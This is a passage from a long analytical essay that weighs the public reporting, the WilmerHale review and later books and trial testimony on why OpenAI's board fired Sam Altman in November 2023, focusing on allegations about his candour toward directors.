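The day after the Times report, OpenAI announced that the official inquiry had ended. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker with Andrew Marantz, said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the directors who fired Altman had demanded the inquiry as a condition of leaving.

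When Altman returned, he told staff that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would oversee an independent review. Messages published by Altman and Taylor show that by 8 December, the day the Bloomberg and Post stories appeared, only Taylor and Summers were on the committee overseeing it. Leaving D'Angelo out made sense, since he had voted for the firing and would be a witness. The committee chose two WilmerHale lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie B. Levin.

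Critics have questioned how independent the committee was. Farrow describes Taylor and Summers as directors whom Altman helped install. Altman had publicly thanked both for doing "an incredible amount to support the mission" during the crisis. But The New York Times reported in December that the old directors had proposed Taylor and D'Angelo had suggested Summers. Both sides had accepted both men, though everyone involved wanted the company to settle down.

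The lawyers took three months. According to the summary that OpenAI published on 8 March 2024, they conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that a "breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman had led to the firing. They also found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI's board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his board seat. It also added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo as directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

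By OpenAI's account, WilmerHale found that the board was free to fire Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal." Many people took this as an acquittal, but the phrase means only that the board did not have to fire him. Very little that a chief executive does obliges a board to dismiss him, though it may do so merely because it has stopped believing him. OpenAI did not publish any conclusion from the lawyers about whether the directors were right to fire Altman.

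In a finding that received less attention, WilmerHale concluded that the board's announcement of 17 November, including the candour statement, "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This rules out the idea that the directors used candour as a cover for some hidden reason, such as a frightening discovery or a fight over product launches. But it does not establish that Altman had misled them, because the lawyers may have meant only that the directors sincerely believed he had. OpenAI gave no example of a statement that the lawyers had tested and found true or false.

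According to the summary, the lawyers also found that the board had not fired Altman because it thought OpenAI's products were unsafe or insecure, or because the company was developing them too fast. Nor had it acted over the company's finances or over what OpenAI had told its investors, customers and partners. This list closely resembles the one in Lightcap's memo from the day after the firing. Like the memo, the summary leaves open whether Altman had misled the directors about any of those subjects.

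WilmerHale also criticised the old board for acting on an "abridged timeframe", without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to the directors' concerns. It found that the directors had thought removing him would ease internal management problems, and had not expected it to destabilise the company. The December reports support much of this. The directors wanted to surprise Altman because they feared he would outmanoeuvre them if he heard of the plan. They may have been right, but the secrecy meant that nobody tested their evidence before they acted on it.

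Taylor said that the board's conclusion about Altman and Brockman was unanimous, so D'Angelo, a member of that board, had joined in declaring Altman the right leader. This often overlooked fact counts in Altman's favour because D'Angelo had voted to fire him in November and knew the old board's evidence. D'Angelo might have changed his mind about the evidence, or he might have decided that a second fight would wreck the company. He did not explain his vote publicly.

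### Who heard the findings

OpenAI published the summary but no report. In April 2026, Farrow and Marantz reported that WilmerHale had delivered its findings only orally. When the summary came out, an outsider could have assumed that the company was keeping a longer document private. Farrow said the public only ever got a press release of about 800 words. By contrast, he said, the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, led to published reports of hundreds of pages.

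A company can have an ordinary legal reason to avoid a written report, since an opponent in court may obtain it. Musk had sued OpenAI a week before the review ended, and the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining whether Altman had misled investors. But a board that wants to know whether its chief executive tells the truth has an equally ordinary reason to want the findings in writing, because directors change and memories of a briefing fade.

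The remaining dispute is about who received the briefings. OpenAI's summary mentions several briefings to the special committee, Taylor and Summers, and none to anyone else. When Farrow and Marantz asked Altman, he said he believed that everyone who joined the board after his reinstatement had received them too. A person with direct knowledge of the situation told them, "That's an absolute, outright lie." To Farrow, Altman's statement appeared to be untrue, though he allowed that Altman might have been misinformed.

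Altman qualified his account with the word "believed", and the person contradicting him is anonymous. But the dispute should be easy to settle, because each director who joined after November 2023 knows whether they were briefed. Some directors told the magazine that doubts about the review might create "a need for another investigation", which suggests that some were not satisfied with what they had heard.

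The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, goes further and calls the investigation "mostly fake". He interprets the magazine's reporting to mean that Taylor and Summers confined the inquiry to possible crimes and were looking for a way to acquit Altman. That seems inconsistent with the published description, in which the lawyers also evaluated management and governance issues. The lawyers interviewed former directors and read a great many documents, so "fake" is too strong. The better criticism is that only a very small group can check what the lawyers concluded from this evidence.

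### Toner's interview

On 28 May 2024, 193 days after the firing, Toner described the board's reasons at length, under her own name, on The TED AI Show, a podcast. She said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and "in some cases" had been "outright lying to the board" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She said she could not share every example, but she gave four.

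The board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said. This became the most famous line of the interview, and Fortune put it in the headline. It is probably her weakest example. OpenAI's staff had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, and outside developers had been able to use its underlying model since that March. Few people at the company expected it to become the fastest-growing product in the industry. Toner accused Altman of not telling the board about the launch, but did not claim that he had lied about it.

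She repeated the story under oath in 2026, testifying that she had found out about the launch from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that she had not been surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed". The episode is therefore better evidence of how little the directors normally heard than of a particular deception. A board that oversees a company on behalf of humanity should probably not learn of even a seemingly minor product launch from social media.

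She said that Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had on multiple occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. These were the more serious charges, and they went well beyond the December reports.

After her paper came out, Toner said, Altman "started lying to other board members" to try to push her off the board. The New Yorker and Bloomberg had reported the same account in December without a named source. Toner thought the press had greatly exaggerated the paper's role. The directors were already seriously discussing firing Altman when the dispute over the paper began in late October, and it further damaged their trust in him.

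Toner also described the complaints that had reached the Post. She said two executives had told the board in October that they could not trust Altman. They used the phrase "psychological abuse", said he was the wrong person to lead the company to artificial general intelligence, and supplied screenshots and other documentation. Toner said both had since tried to play down what they told the board. She did not name them or publish the screenshots.

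Toner then explained why the staff had turned against the directors. She said employees had heard that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and a lot of their money depended on the pending share sale. Another reason, which she thought had gone unreported, was "how scared people are to go against Sam", as Quartz quoted her. She said some employees had seen him retaliate against critics and feared he would do the same to them.

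Toner's claims about Altman's earlier career were easier for her critics to dispute. She said that Y Combinator had fired him, and that managers at Loopt had twice asked their board to fire him. The Wall Street Journal had already reported the Loopt story, but Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, denied that Y Combinator had fired Altman. He said that he had asked Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI, and that Altman chose OpenAI. An ultimatum of that kind is not quite a firing, so Toner had overstated what happened.

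Taylor replied for OpenAI, "We are disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues." He cited WilmerHale's finding that the firing had not arisen from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors and customers. He added that more than 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement.

Taylor did not say that any of Toner's examples was false. He could easily have said that Altman had told the board about ChatGPT or had disclosed the fund, and he had access to the people and records that could have shown it. A chairman may have good reasons not to argue with a former director point by point. But Taylor did not address Toner's main claim, that the directors could not believe Altman. He responded instead to the idea that they had fired Altman because a product was dangerous, which she had not claimed.

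That same week Taylor and Summers also replied to an article in The Economist by Toner and McCauley, who had argued that AI companies cannot govern themselves under the pressure of profit. The two men wrote that they had found Altman forthcoming with them. Having worked with him for six months gives their opinion some weight, but it is weak evidence of how he had treated the old directors, because anyone dismissed by one board over candour would be careful with the next.

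### Why the firing still seemed unexplained

On 11 March 2024, 9to5Mac's *Sam Altman officially rejoins the OpenAI board after internal review* (2024) said the mystery of what led to Altman's removal "remains unsolved". Good Morning America's report on the review called the firing his "unexplained exit". Bloomberg had published the alleged remark about McCauley three months earlier. Even in April 2026, David Remnick, the editor of The New Yorker, described the firing as "mired in secrecy and confusion" in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*.

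| Published | Days after the firing | Where | What it added | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | 14 | The New Yorker | Altman allegedly misrepresented directors' views about removing Toner | An unnamed person familiar with the board's discussions |
| 8 December 2023 | 21 | Bloomberg | The remark he allegedly attributed to McCauley, and his offer to apologise | Unnamed people familiar with the board's thinking |
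| 8 December 2023 | 21 | The Washington Post | Senior staff complained of psychological abuse and some feared retaliation | Two unnamed people familiar with the board's thinking |
| 7 March 2024 | 111 | The New York Times | Murati had criticised Altman to the board | Unnamed people, who Murati said were former directors |
| 8 March 2024 | 112 | OpenAI's summary | The candour statement reflected the board's real reasons | WilmerHale, through OpenAI |
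| 28 May 2024 | 193 | The TED AI Show | ChatGPT, the fund and the safety processes, as examples of one pattern | Toner, on the record |

No single publication had the whole story. The New Yorker reported the accusation, Bloomberg published the quotation, the Post described the frightened employees and the Times named Murati. Some of these articles were behind paywalls. Each newsroom also put its own part first. The Daily Beast's *Senior OpenAI Leaders Claimed Sam Altman Was ‘Psychologically Abusive’ Before Ouster* retold the Post's story as one about a harsh boss, while the Times presented its December narrative as a struggle between people who feared AI and people who wanted to build it. A reader of both could reasonably have thought that the press was still guessing.

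The use of anonymous sources added to the doubts. Commenting on the Post's story on Slashdot, one reader complained, "The problem is these are all hearsay." Another asked why, if Altman was so abusive, the staff had all rallied around him. These objections were sensible in December 2023, because no newspaper had printed a screenshot or a memo, and the accusers had lost a power struggle with Altman.

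By the spring of 2024, the public knew what the directors accused Altman of but could not check the accusations, so the belief that nobody had explained the firing was partly right. The case was also hard to summarise because the directors described a pattern rather than one decisive fact, and Toner admitted that Altman could always find an innocuous explanation for any single incident.

The review that the departing directors had asked for also delayed their explanation. In December the board declined to elaborate on its reasons while the review was under way. Toner described the podcast as her first long interview since the review had closed. By the time the podcast came out, the share sale had gone through, Altman was back on the board, and OpenAI's directors had declared their full confidence in him.

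## Keach Hagey's account of the board's evidence

Toner gave each of her examples on the podcast in May 2024 in a sentence or two, with few dates and no documents. Ten months later, Keach Hagey, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, published many of the missing details, including how the directors had checked what Altman told them and who had helped them.

Hagey's account first appeared in the Journal as "The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI", a long excerpt from her book *The Optimist*. The technology blogger Gruber (2025) linked to the excerpt on 30 March 2025, so anything Hagey was the first to report became public about 500 days after the firing. The book was published in May.

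### A biography with Altman's cooperation

Hagey and her colleague Berber Jin profiled Altman for The Wall Street Journal in spring 2023, before the board fired him, and the profile grew into her book, according to Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*. The Journal followed the firing closely, and its podcast series about OpenAI, *Artificial* (2024), ended that January with an episode on it.

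*The Optimist* covers Altman's life from his childhood in St. Louis onwards. The publisher W. W. Norton's page for the book cites "more than two hundred interviews", and OPEX Society's *Keach Hagey* puts the number above 250. Hagey talked to Altman's family, friends, teachers and co-founders. She also talked to Altman himself, according to *OpenAI Saga Part 4*, a blogger's retelling of the affair.

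Hagey drew on a wider range of people than the December 2023 reporters, who relied heavily on a few sources close to the board. Her reporting also gave Altman a chance to answer. She did not write *The Optimist* as an indictment, and Publishers Weekly wrote that she portrays him as "the ultimate comeback kid".

The excerpt opens at a dinner where the investor Peter Thiel warns Altman that effective altruists have taken over OpenAI. In *OpenAI #12*, a detailed commentary on the excerpt, Zvi worried that many readers would stop there and take Thiel's warning as the explanation for the firing. Hagey devotes the rest of the excerpt to more ordinary events, in which Altman allegedly misinformed people or left things out. Zvi had sided with the directors since 2023 and felt vindicated, which is a reason to discount his verdicts somewhat, but he went through her facts one by one.

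### Three safety approvals and a test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, that was meant to approve models before release. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which depended on management to report the committee's decisions.

In winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the excerpt by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Toner later found that the committee had approved only one.

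This is a good test of candour because whether a committee has approved something is a matter of fact. Altman may have passed on a mistake by one of his staff, or assumed that two pending approvals were a formality. Confusion is more plausible if the committee was careless about its decisions, and Robertson and Lopatto reported that Toner, in her 2026 deposition, described its methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Still, Altman was assuring his supervisors that safety checks had taken place, and Toner had to discover for herself that two of the three had not.

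In the second incident, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the committee had approved it. Windows Central, retelling Hagey's report, says an independent director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting. Altman had been at that meeting and had not mentioned the test.

Accounts differ on how much of this was Altman's fault. Zvi writes that he "allowed" Microsoft to run the test, while DeepLearning.AI's summary accuses him only of failing to tell the board about it. The second charge is easier to support, because Microsoft ran the test and Altman may have had little say in it beforehand. But if he knew about it by the time of the meeting, he met with the board without mentioning a breach of the main safety procedure that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, its largest backer. An employee thought a director ought to know about the test, which suggests that it was not a secret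 inside the company.

Zvi also argues that the test in India may have had permanent effects. The model was an early form of "Sydney", the Microsoft chatbot later notorious for hostile conversations, and he thinks records of its behaviour entered the training data of later systems. This is speculative, and the directors' complaint does not depend on it. A report on the 2026 trial, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, lists the India deployment among the red flags that led the board to fire Altman.

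Both incidents are consistent with a narrow reading of Lightcap's memo, but employees who read it the day after the firing could not have guessed that anything similar had happened.

### The Startup Fund

OpenAI launched its Startup Fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, and the fund grew to $175 million. In the summer of 2023, a director learned by chance that OpenAI's investors would not share in the fund's profits. The directors asked why. Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* describes "months of obfuscation" before they learned that Altman owned the fund personally.

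Altman said that the arrangement was temporary, that he had made it for tax reasons and that he did not benefit from it. He repeated this under oath in May 2026, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Lopatto and Field (2026), in their live coverage, quote him as saying he "temporarily held the gp position". A general partner, or GP, controls an investment fund and usually takes a share of its profits. Altman said he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that anyone else in the position would have faced "adverse tax consequences". He also said he never received any money from the fund.

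This is a fairly good answer to the suspicion that Altman was enriching himself. No director has shown that he made money from the fund, and it is believable that his name was put on the papers because he was the only executive without equity.

That doesn't explain why the directors had to find out by accident. An innocent tax arrangement takes about a minute to describe, and Altman had been telling the board that he had no financial interest in the company. Because OpenAI restricted its directors' financial interests, the board needed to know about anything that might count as one, even if it paid him nothing. "Temporarily" also understates how long he had control of the fund. He gave it up in April 2024, more than two years after the fund's launch and five months after the firing (Fortune, 2024).

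This incident requires the least trust in any witness, because Altman agrees that he held the position. The disagreement is over what he told the directors and when.

### The legal department and GPT-4 Turbo

GPT-4 Turbo was a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced at its November developer conference. Altman told Murati that the legal department had said the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer, who told her he had not said that. She had Altman's claim in a message on Slack, the company's internal chat system, and the directors later received a screenshot of it.

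Murati confirmed the story in a video deposition that Musk's lawyers played in court in May 2026. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth when he made that statement. Murati answered "no" and said she had sent the model to the committee anyway (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, stressed that she could have faced prosecution for a false answer. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

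The screenshot shows what Altman told Murati, but not what a lawyer had told Altman. The directors needed Kwon for that, and he could speak only for his own conversations. Altman might have talked to someone else in the legal department, or mistaken a casual remark for a formal opinion. The lawyer who questioned Murati under oath also asked only for her understanding, so her "no" is evidence that she believed Altman had lied, but weaker evidence of what he was thinking.

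Even so, this is one of the stronger pieces of evidence, because it includes a message in Altman's own words and a denial from the person best placed to know. Zvi judges the episode harshly but concedes that skipping the committee for this model "was not crazy". If so, Altman could have argued openly for an exemption. Attributing the decision to the lawyers made it much harder for Murati to object, but this worked only as long as she didn't check with them.

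### Murati's complaints

Sutskever led the directors to Murati. Soon after they learned who owned the fund, he called Toner, which he rarely did. He would not say what was on his mind and suggested that she talk to Murati instead.

Murati told Toner that Altman's management style was toxic. Brockman was supposed to report to her, but whenever they disagreed he went to Altman instead. When she gave Altman feedback about problems like this, he began bringing the head of human resources to their one-on-one meetings. He did this for weeks, she said, until she assured him she would not share her feedback with the board.

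Bringing in human resources is an ordinary step when two executives have fallen out, and Altman may have wanted a witness to protect himself. The alleged condition, that Murati keep her criticism from the board, is much more serious. The independent directors did not work at OpenAI and learned about the company mainly from its executives. If Altman pressed his chief technology officer to withhold criticism from them, he was interfering with their ability to supervise him. A third person attended these meetings and could settle what happened, but this part of the story comes from Murati.

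Hagey's sequence also helps resolve an earlier disagreement over who approached whom. Isaac (2024), a New York Times reporter, wrote in March that Murati had "approached the board with concerns", while Murati insisted that the board had asked her. If Toner contacted Murati on Sutskever's advice, Murati was right about that. She had also told staff that she gave the directors only the feedback she had already given Altman, which is harder to reconcile with sending them screenshots of his messages.

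Those screenshots became the core of the Sutskever memos. Sutskever also had complaints about Altman himself. Altman had promised both him and Jakub Pachocki that they could set the direction of OpenAI's research, and the resulting confusion set the company back months. This is probably what Sutskever meant when he told staff after the firing that Altman had given two people the same project. Employees took it as a minor complaint about management because he didn't mention that he was one of the two people or that the project was the company's research agenda.

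According to Al-Sibai, Sutskever had been waiting years for the right moment to move against Altman. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported Sutskever's testimony that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing. He and Murati sent the evidence to the independent directors as long PDF files in Gmail messages set to expire. On 16 November, the day of the vote, the other directors told him they had worried that he was a spy sent to test their loyalty.

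The directors counted on Murati's support, but they did not tell her why they had fired Altman, even though much of the evidence had come from her. They also kept quiet in public because they feared exposing her as a source. During the crisis, Murati joined other executives in threatening to quit unless the directors explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes.

In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field (2026) wrote that Murati's records "mostly confuse her own story". She may have wanted the board to restrain Altman and been appalled when it fired him without a plan, which would explain her conduct. But anyone who relies on her evidence has to accept that she also worked to bring him back. She testified that her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In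 OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

### Toner's paper and the remark about McCauley

In October 2023 Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about costly signals that Toner had co-written. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* defines these signals as pledges or actions that governments and companies would suffer for going back on. *Decoding Intentions* argues that because promises are easy to make, a rival has more reason to believe one when breaking it would hurt whoever made it.

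One of the paper's examples compared OpenAI with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar. The paper presented this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". ConstableJelly (2023), commenting on a news story about the dispute, objected that the press had misread the paper, which was meant to help policymakers judge intentions, not to tell companies how to behave. That is a fair description of the paper as a whole, but Altman understandably disliked a passage that praised a competitor at OpenAI's expense and carried the name of one of his own directors.

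By 27 November, Axios (2023) had described the paper as a known "source of tension" between Altman and the board. Altman could properly have asked the directors to discuss whether Toner should stay. Hagey reports that he instead told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board because of the paper. McCauley had not said this, and the directors concluded that Altman had made it up to get rid of Toner.

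Bloomberg had published the alleged remark in December 2023 without saying which directors had heard it. Sutskever's involvement makes the allegation more serious because he may have held the deciding vote on removing Toner. If the 2016 bylaws still applied, removing a director took four of the six votes. Altman and Brockman had two, so with McCauley apparently in favour, Sutskever's would have been the fourth. Altman may never have planned a formal vote, since Toner might have resigned once she believed most of her colleagues wanted her gone. Either way, Sutskever was more likely to agree to her removal if he thought McCauley already had.

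The plan, if it was one, also depended on two directors, Sutskever and McCauley, not comparing notes. They did, so Sutskever could attest to what Altman had told him and McCauley to what she had not said. McCauley discussed the incident in her testimony at the 2026 trial. Altman's side had told Bloomberg that he remembered the conversations differently. He may have turned a vague remark by McCauley into a firm opinion, as people do when they want support, but "Toner should leave the board" is hard to mishear. Bloomberg also reported that during the crisis he had offered to apologise for misrepresenting directors' views.

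According to Zvi, Hagey called this the most egregious of the alleged lies. Zvi considers it enough on its own to justify the firing. It fits the board's candour statement better than the other incidents do, because the directors could not oversee Altman together if he was misinforming them about each other.

### Records, recollections and motives

Much of the excerpt had been public in outline for a year or more, but it felt new enough that Platformer titled its article *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI*.

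| Allegation | Who supplied the evidence | What the public had heard by the end of May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three GPT-4 enhancements lacked approval | Toner | Her general claim that Altman gave inaccurate information about safety processes |
| Altman did not mention the India test | An OpenAI employee | The directors had not mentioned it |
| Altman owned the Startup Fund | A director who learned of a problem by chance | His ownership, and Toner's complaint that he had not disclosed it |
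| Altman falsely cited the legal department on GPT-4 Turbo | Murati, after checking with Kwon | The directors had not mentioned it |
| Altman invented McCauley's view of Toner | Sutskever and McCauley | The alleged remark and McCauley's denial |
| Altman pressed Murati not to share feedback with the board | Murati | That Murati had criticised him to the directors |

The main strength of the evidence is that it came from several people. Toner checked the approvals, an employee mentioned India, a director learned of the fund by chance, and Murati had the Slack message. Sutskever's resentment over Pachocki can't explain all of that. Toner testified in 2026 that the cause was "a pattern of behavior" and no single event (Fortune, 2026). Hagey's details support her at least in showing that different people had noticed similar things at different times.

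However, there is less independent confirmation than the number of complaints suggests. In 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that senior leaders had accused Altman of cultivating "a toxic culture of lying", and Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* repeated the phrase. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that jurors heard it two years later in a former director's recorded testimony. Musk's lawyer then put it to Altman on the stand. All of this may go back to the same couple of executives, though a reader could easily count it as three or four accusations.

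Each of the main witnesses also had something at stake. Altman had tried to push Toner off the board, and the two had clashed often since she joined in 2021, according to anonymous sources in the Journal, cited by Robison. McCauley lost her seat after voting against him. Sutskever had lost influence inside the company. By the time of her deposition, Murati ran another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. These interests are reasons to prefer the records to the witnesses' recollections, but they don't show that the witnesses lied. Murati had little to gain from revealing that she supplied screenshots against Altman and then helped to reinstate him.

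The way the directors gathered their evidence also weakens it, though less obviously. Sutskever testified that the independent directors asked him to collect supporting screenshots (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). By then they already distrusted Altman. A chief executive makes thousands of statements to colleagues each year, and a motivated person with access to the company's chat system could probably find a few dozen bad ones from almost anybody. The length of the list therefore proves little. The better evidence is the handful of incidents in which Altman told someone something specific that another person could check, such as the number of approvals or McCauley's opinion.

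Altman's answers at the trial were mostly general. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and he blamed the conflict on "misunderstandings". When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, he replied, "I do not think so," Hairsine reported for the German broadcaster DW. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman and OpenAI. But Musk's case was about OpenAI's shift toward profit, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told the directors.

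Zvi thinks that, given Hagey's facts, either the directors had a duty to fire Altman or they are "outright lying about what happened". But the directors could be honest and still have mistaken confusion for intent in some cases, especially over the approvals. Even if they were right about every incident, they may have had other options, such as showing Altman the Slack message and McCauley's denial and asking him to explain. They didn't do this because they were afraid of what he would do with the warning, so there is no record of how he would have answered in November 2023, before he had lawyers and two years to think about it.

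## Karen Hao's first article and her book compared

Karen Hao first tried to explain the firing on 19 November 2023, when she and Charlie Warzel published an article in The Atlantic about the conflicts inside OpenAI. Altman was still negotiating with the directors at the time. Hao's book, *Empire of AI*, came out on 20 May 2025, 550 days after the firing and the same day as Hagey's biography. Comparing Hao's article with her book shows how much a well-informed reporter could find out in two days, and how much of it she still believed when the book came out.

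Hao knew OpenAI better than most reporters. She had covered it since 2019, and after ChatGPT came out she left The Wall Street Journal to write a book about the company. She was in the middle of an interview when news of the firing broke, according to Big Think, an online magazine that spoke to her after the book was published.

### The Atlantic's article of November 2023

*Inside the chaos at OpenAI* (Hao and Warzel, 2023) relied on ten interviews with current and former employees. It argued that ChatGPT had split the company between people who wanted to build and sell products quickly and people who feared what the technology might do.

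Hao's first article says that OpenAI released ChatGPT so quietly that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice. Some who did know bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage that Willison (2023) copied onto his blog. Brockman tweeted that it had reached a million users within five days.

Toner later complained that the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, but safety staff missed the launch too, which suggests general carelessness more than something Altman arranged.

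ChatGPT's popularity put a heavy strain on the staff. OpenAI had to reassign members of an already small trust-and-safety team, and some employees struggled with their mental health. People found out that a colleague had lost their job when the name disappeared from Slack. After OpenAI released GPT-4, many researchers on the alignment team, which tries to make models behave as intended, thought the release had been too quick and the safety work insufficient.

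Ten employees could describe all this from experience but could not say why the board had acted, because the directors had not told them. Readers could easily miss that gap. Willison praised the article as outstanding and wrote that it "strongly supports the theory" that the firing came from disagreements over commercial speed and safety. The article supported the claim that such disagreements existed, but it offered much less evidence on whether they caused the vote.

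### What Hao said that week

In *The Saga at OpenAI*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Hao for Tech Policy Press on Wednesday 22 November, the last day of the five-day window. She told him that some people had joined OpenAI to develop products, and others because they believed the nonprofit could "slam the brakes" on commercialisation if it had to. ChatGPT convinced both groups that they had been right. The first group saw a hundred million users and wanted to move faster, while the second saw people using the chatbot in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways and wanted to slow down.

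She said the same tension had split the leadership. Altman and Brockman came from start-ups and liked to ship products, while Sutskever increasingly believed that superintelligence would arrive soon. The board acted on the leaders' clash, and the events of the weekend followed.

Hendrix then asked whether it was still true that nobody knew exactly why the board had fired Altman. "We have no idea, absolutely no idea," Hao answered. She did not know who was behind the leaks to the press, or whether Sutskever was a central player or "just the messenger". She said that people knew only the order of events.

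Hao had just told a story in which a clash over speed led to the firing, yet she then said the reason was unknown. She was more honest about the limits of her reporting than many people were about theirs that week, but listeners are much more likely to remember the story than the caveat.

Hao took the same position soon afterwards in a longer interview, Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*. She said everyone was "still completely in the dark" about the board's reasons, but that the conflict between commercial and nonprofit aims "very likely, very strongly" played into them. She had kept questioning current and former employees since the firing, and none of them knew the reason either.

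Hao placed the firing in a series of fights over OpenAI's direction. Musk left in early 2018 after trying to take over the organisation, and withdrew the funding he had promised. In 2020 Dario Amodei fell out with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever over how and when to commercialise GPT-3, an earlier model, and went on to found Anthropic. By Hao's own account, Sutskever was on Altman's side in 2020, which should have raised some doubt that the November 2023 firing was another such fight, though the history made that a natural conclusion.

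Two things Hao told Big Think look different now. She said that some employees found Altman very hard to pin down, which made them nervous, and a few would call him "a little bit duplicitous". She also mentioned a fund, almost certainly the OpenAI Startup Fund, that Altman had started so that OpenAI could invest in other start-ups. People had wondered why an unprofitable company was investing in others, and Hao attributed it to habit, because Altman was an investor.

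Within days of the firing, Hao had heard doubts about Altman's honesty and had come across the fund whose ownership had alarmed the directors. She treated both as matters of personality. Nobody had told her that Altman legally owned the fund or that the directors had spent months asking about it, so it would be unfair to blame her for not recognising either as part of the reason for the firing.

She also named three main characters in the affair: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Murati was not one of them.

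### The sources for *Empire of AI*

For the book, Hao interviewed more than 260 people, over 90 of them current or former OpenAI employees, and used many documents. The Atlantic published an adaptation in May 2025. One of its headlines, *What Really Happened When OpenAI Turned on Sam Altman*, suggested that the magazine could now explain the firing, which it had been unable to do in 2023.

OpenAI and Altman declined to cooperate with Hao. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* called Hagey's biography "the authorised version" and said Hao's lack of access made her account sharper. Shortly before publication, Altman posted online that people should read the books he had taken part in. By Hao's count, those were all the current books about him except hers. She later told Big Think that OpenAI had not responded to the book.

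Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) asked OpenAI and Sutskever about the new material for their Fortune article, *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, but got no reply, and they could not reach Murati. Hao's account therefore has no detailed rebuttal, though this doesn't confirm that it is true. Hao's account also lacks Altman's recollections, which Hagey had, and he might have remembered some conversations differently.

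### How Murati and Sutskever approached the directors

The book's largest addition is an account of two executives who separately took their worries to the directors. SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to the book, describes a meeting between Murati and Toner in September 2023, soon after New York magazine published a profile of Altman. Murati had a reputation inside OpenAI for fixing problems he caused. She told Toner that he said whatever people wanted to hear, sometimes lied or withheld information to do it, and cut people off when they challenged him, and that fame had made him harder to work with.

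Murati had already raised such problems with Altman. He became defensive and froze her out, convinced she was reporting him to the board. She also told Toner that OpenAI was shipping products without enough testing.

Afterwards Murati contacted Toner again and urged the board to find a new independent director who was not an ally of Altman's. This suggests that in September she wanted a stronger board and was not yet asking for a new chief executive. That would help explain why she later worked to bring Altman back.

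Her suggestion of a seventh director would also have let the independents form a majority without Sutskever, who changed his mind on the Monday. A majority would still have been four votes, and they could have supplied all four.

The follow-up is harder to reconcile with her March 2024 statement to staff that she had given the board feedback because it asked. Proposing a director whom Altman did not control went beyond giving the feedback requested.

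Sutskever had different worries, and by the summer of 2023 he was spending half his time on AI safety. He told a group of new researchers that OpenAI would build a bunker to protect its scientists before it released artificial general intelligence. Two other people confirmed to Hao that he often talked about the bunker. According to passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, he was also losing faith that OpenAI could reach its goal, or handle the responsibility, with Altman in charge.

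Hao's sources said that Sutskever thought Altman's behaviour slowed down research and made sound decisions about safety nearly impossible. He told three board members that he didn't think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI".

Sutskever's objection was to Altman in particular. He was presumably willing for somebody to control AGI, since he had spent his career trying to build it. His complaint about slow research also conflicts with the Atlantic's 2023 thesis, which placed him in the faction that wanted to slow down. People around him told Hao that he was both more excited and more afraid than ever, so neither faction's label fits him well.

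### The directors' deliberations

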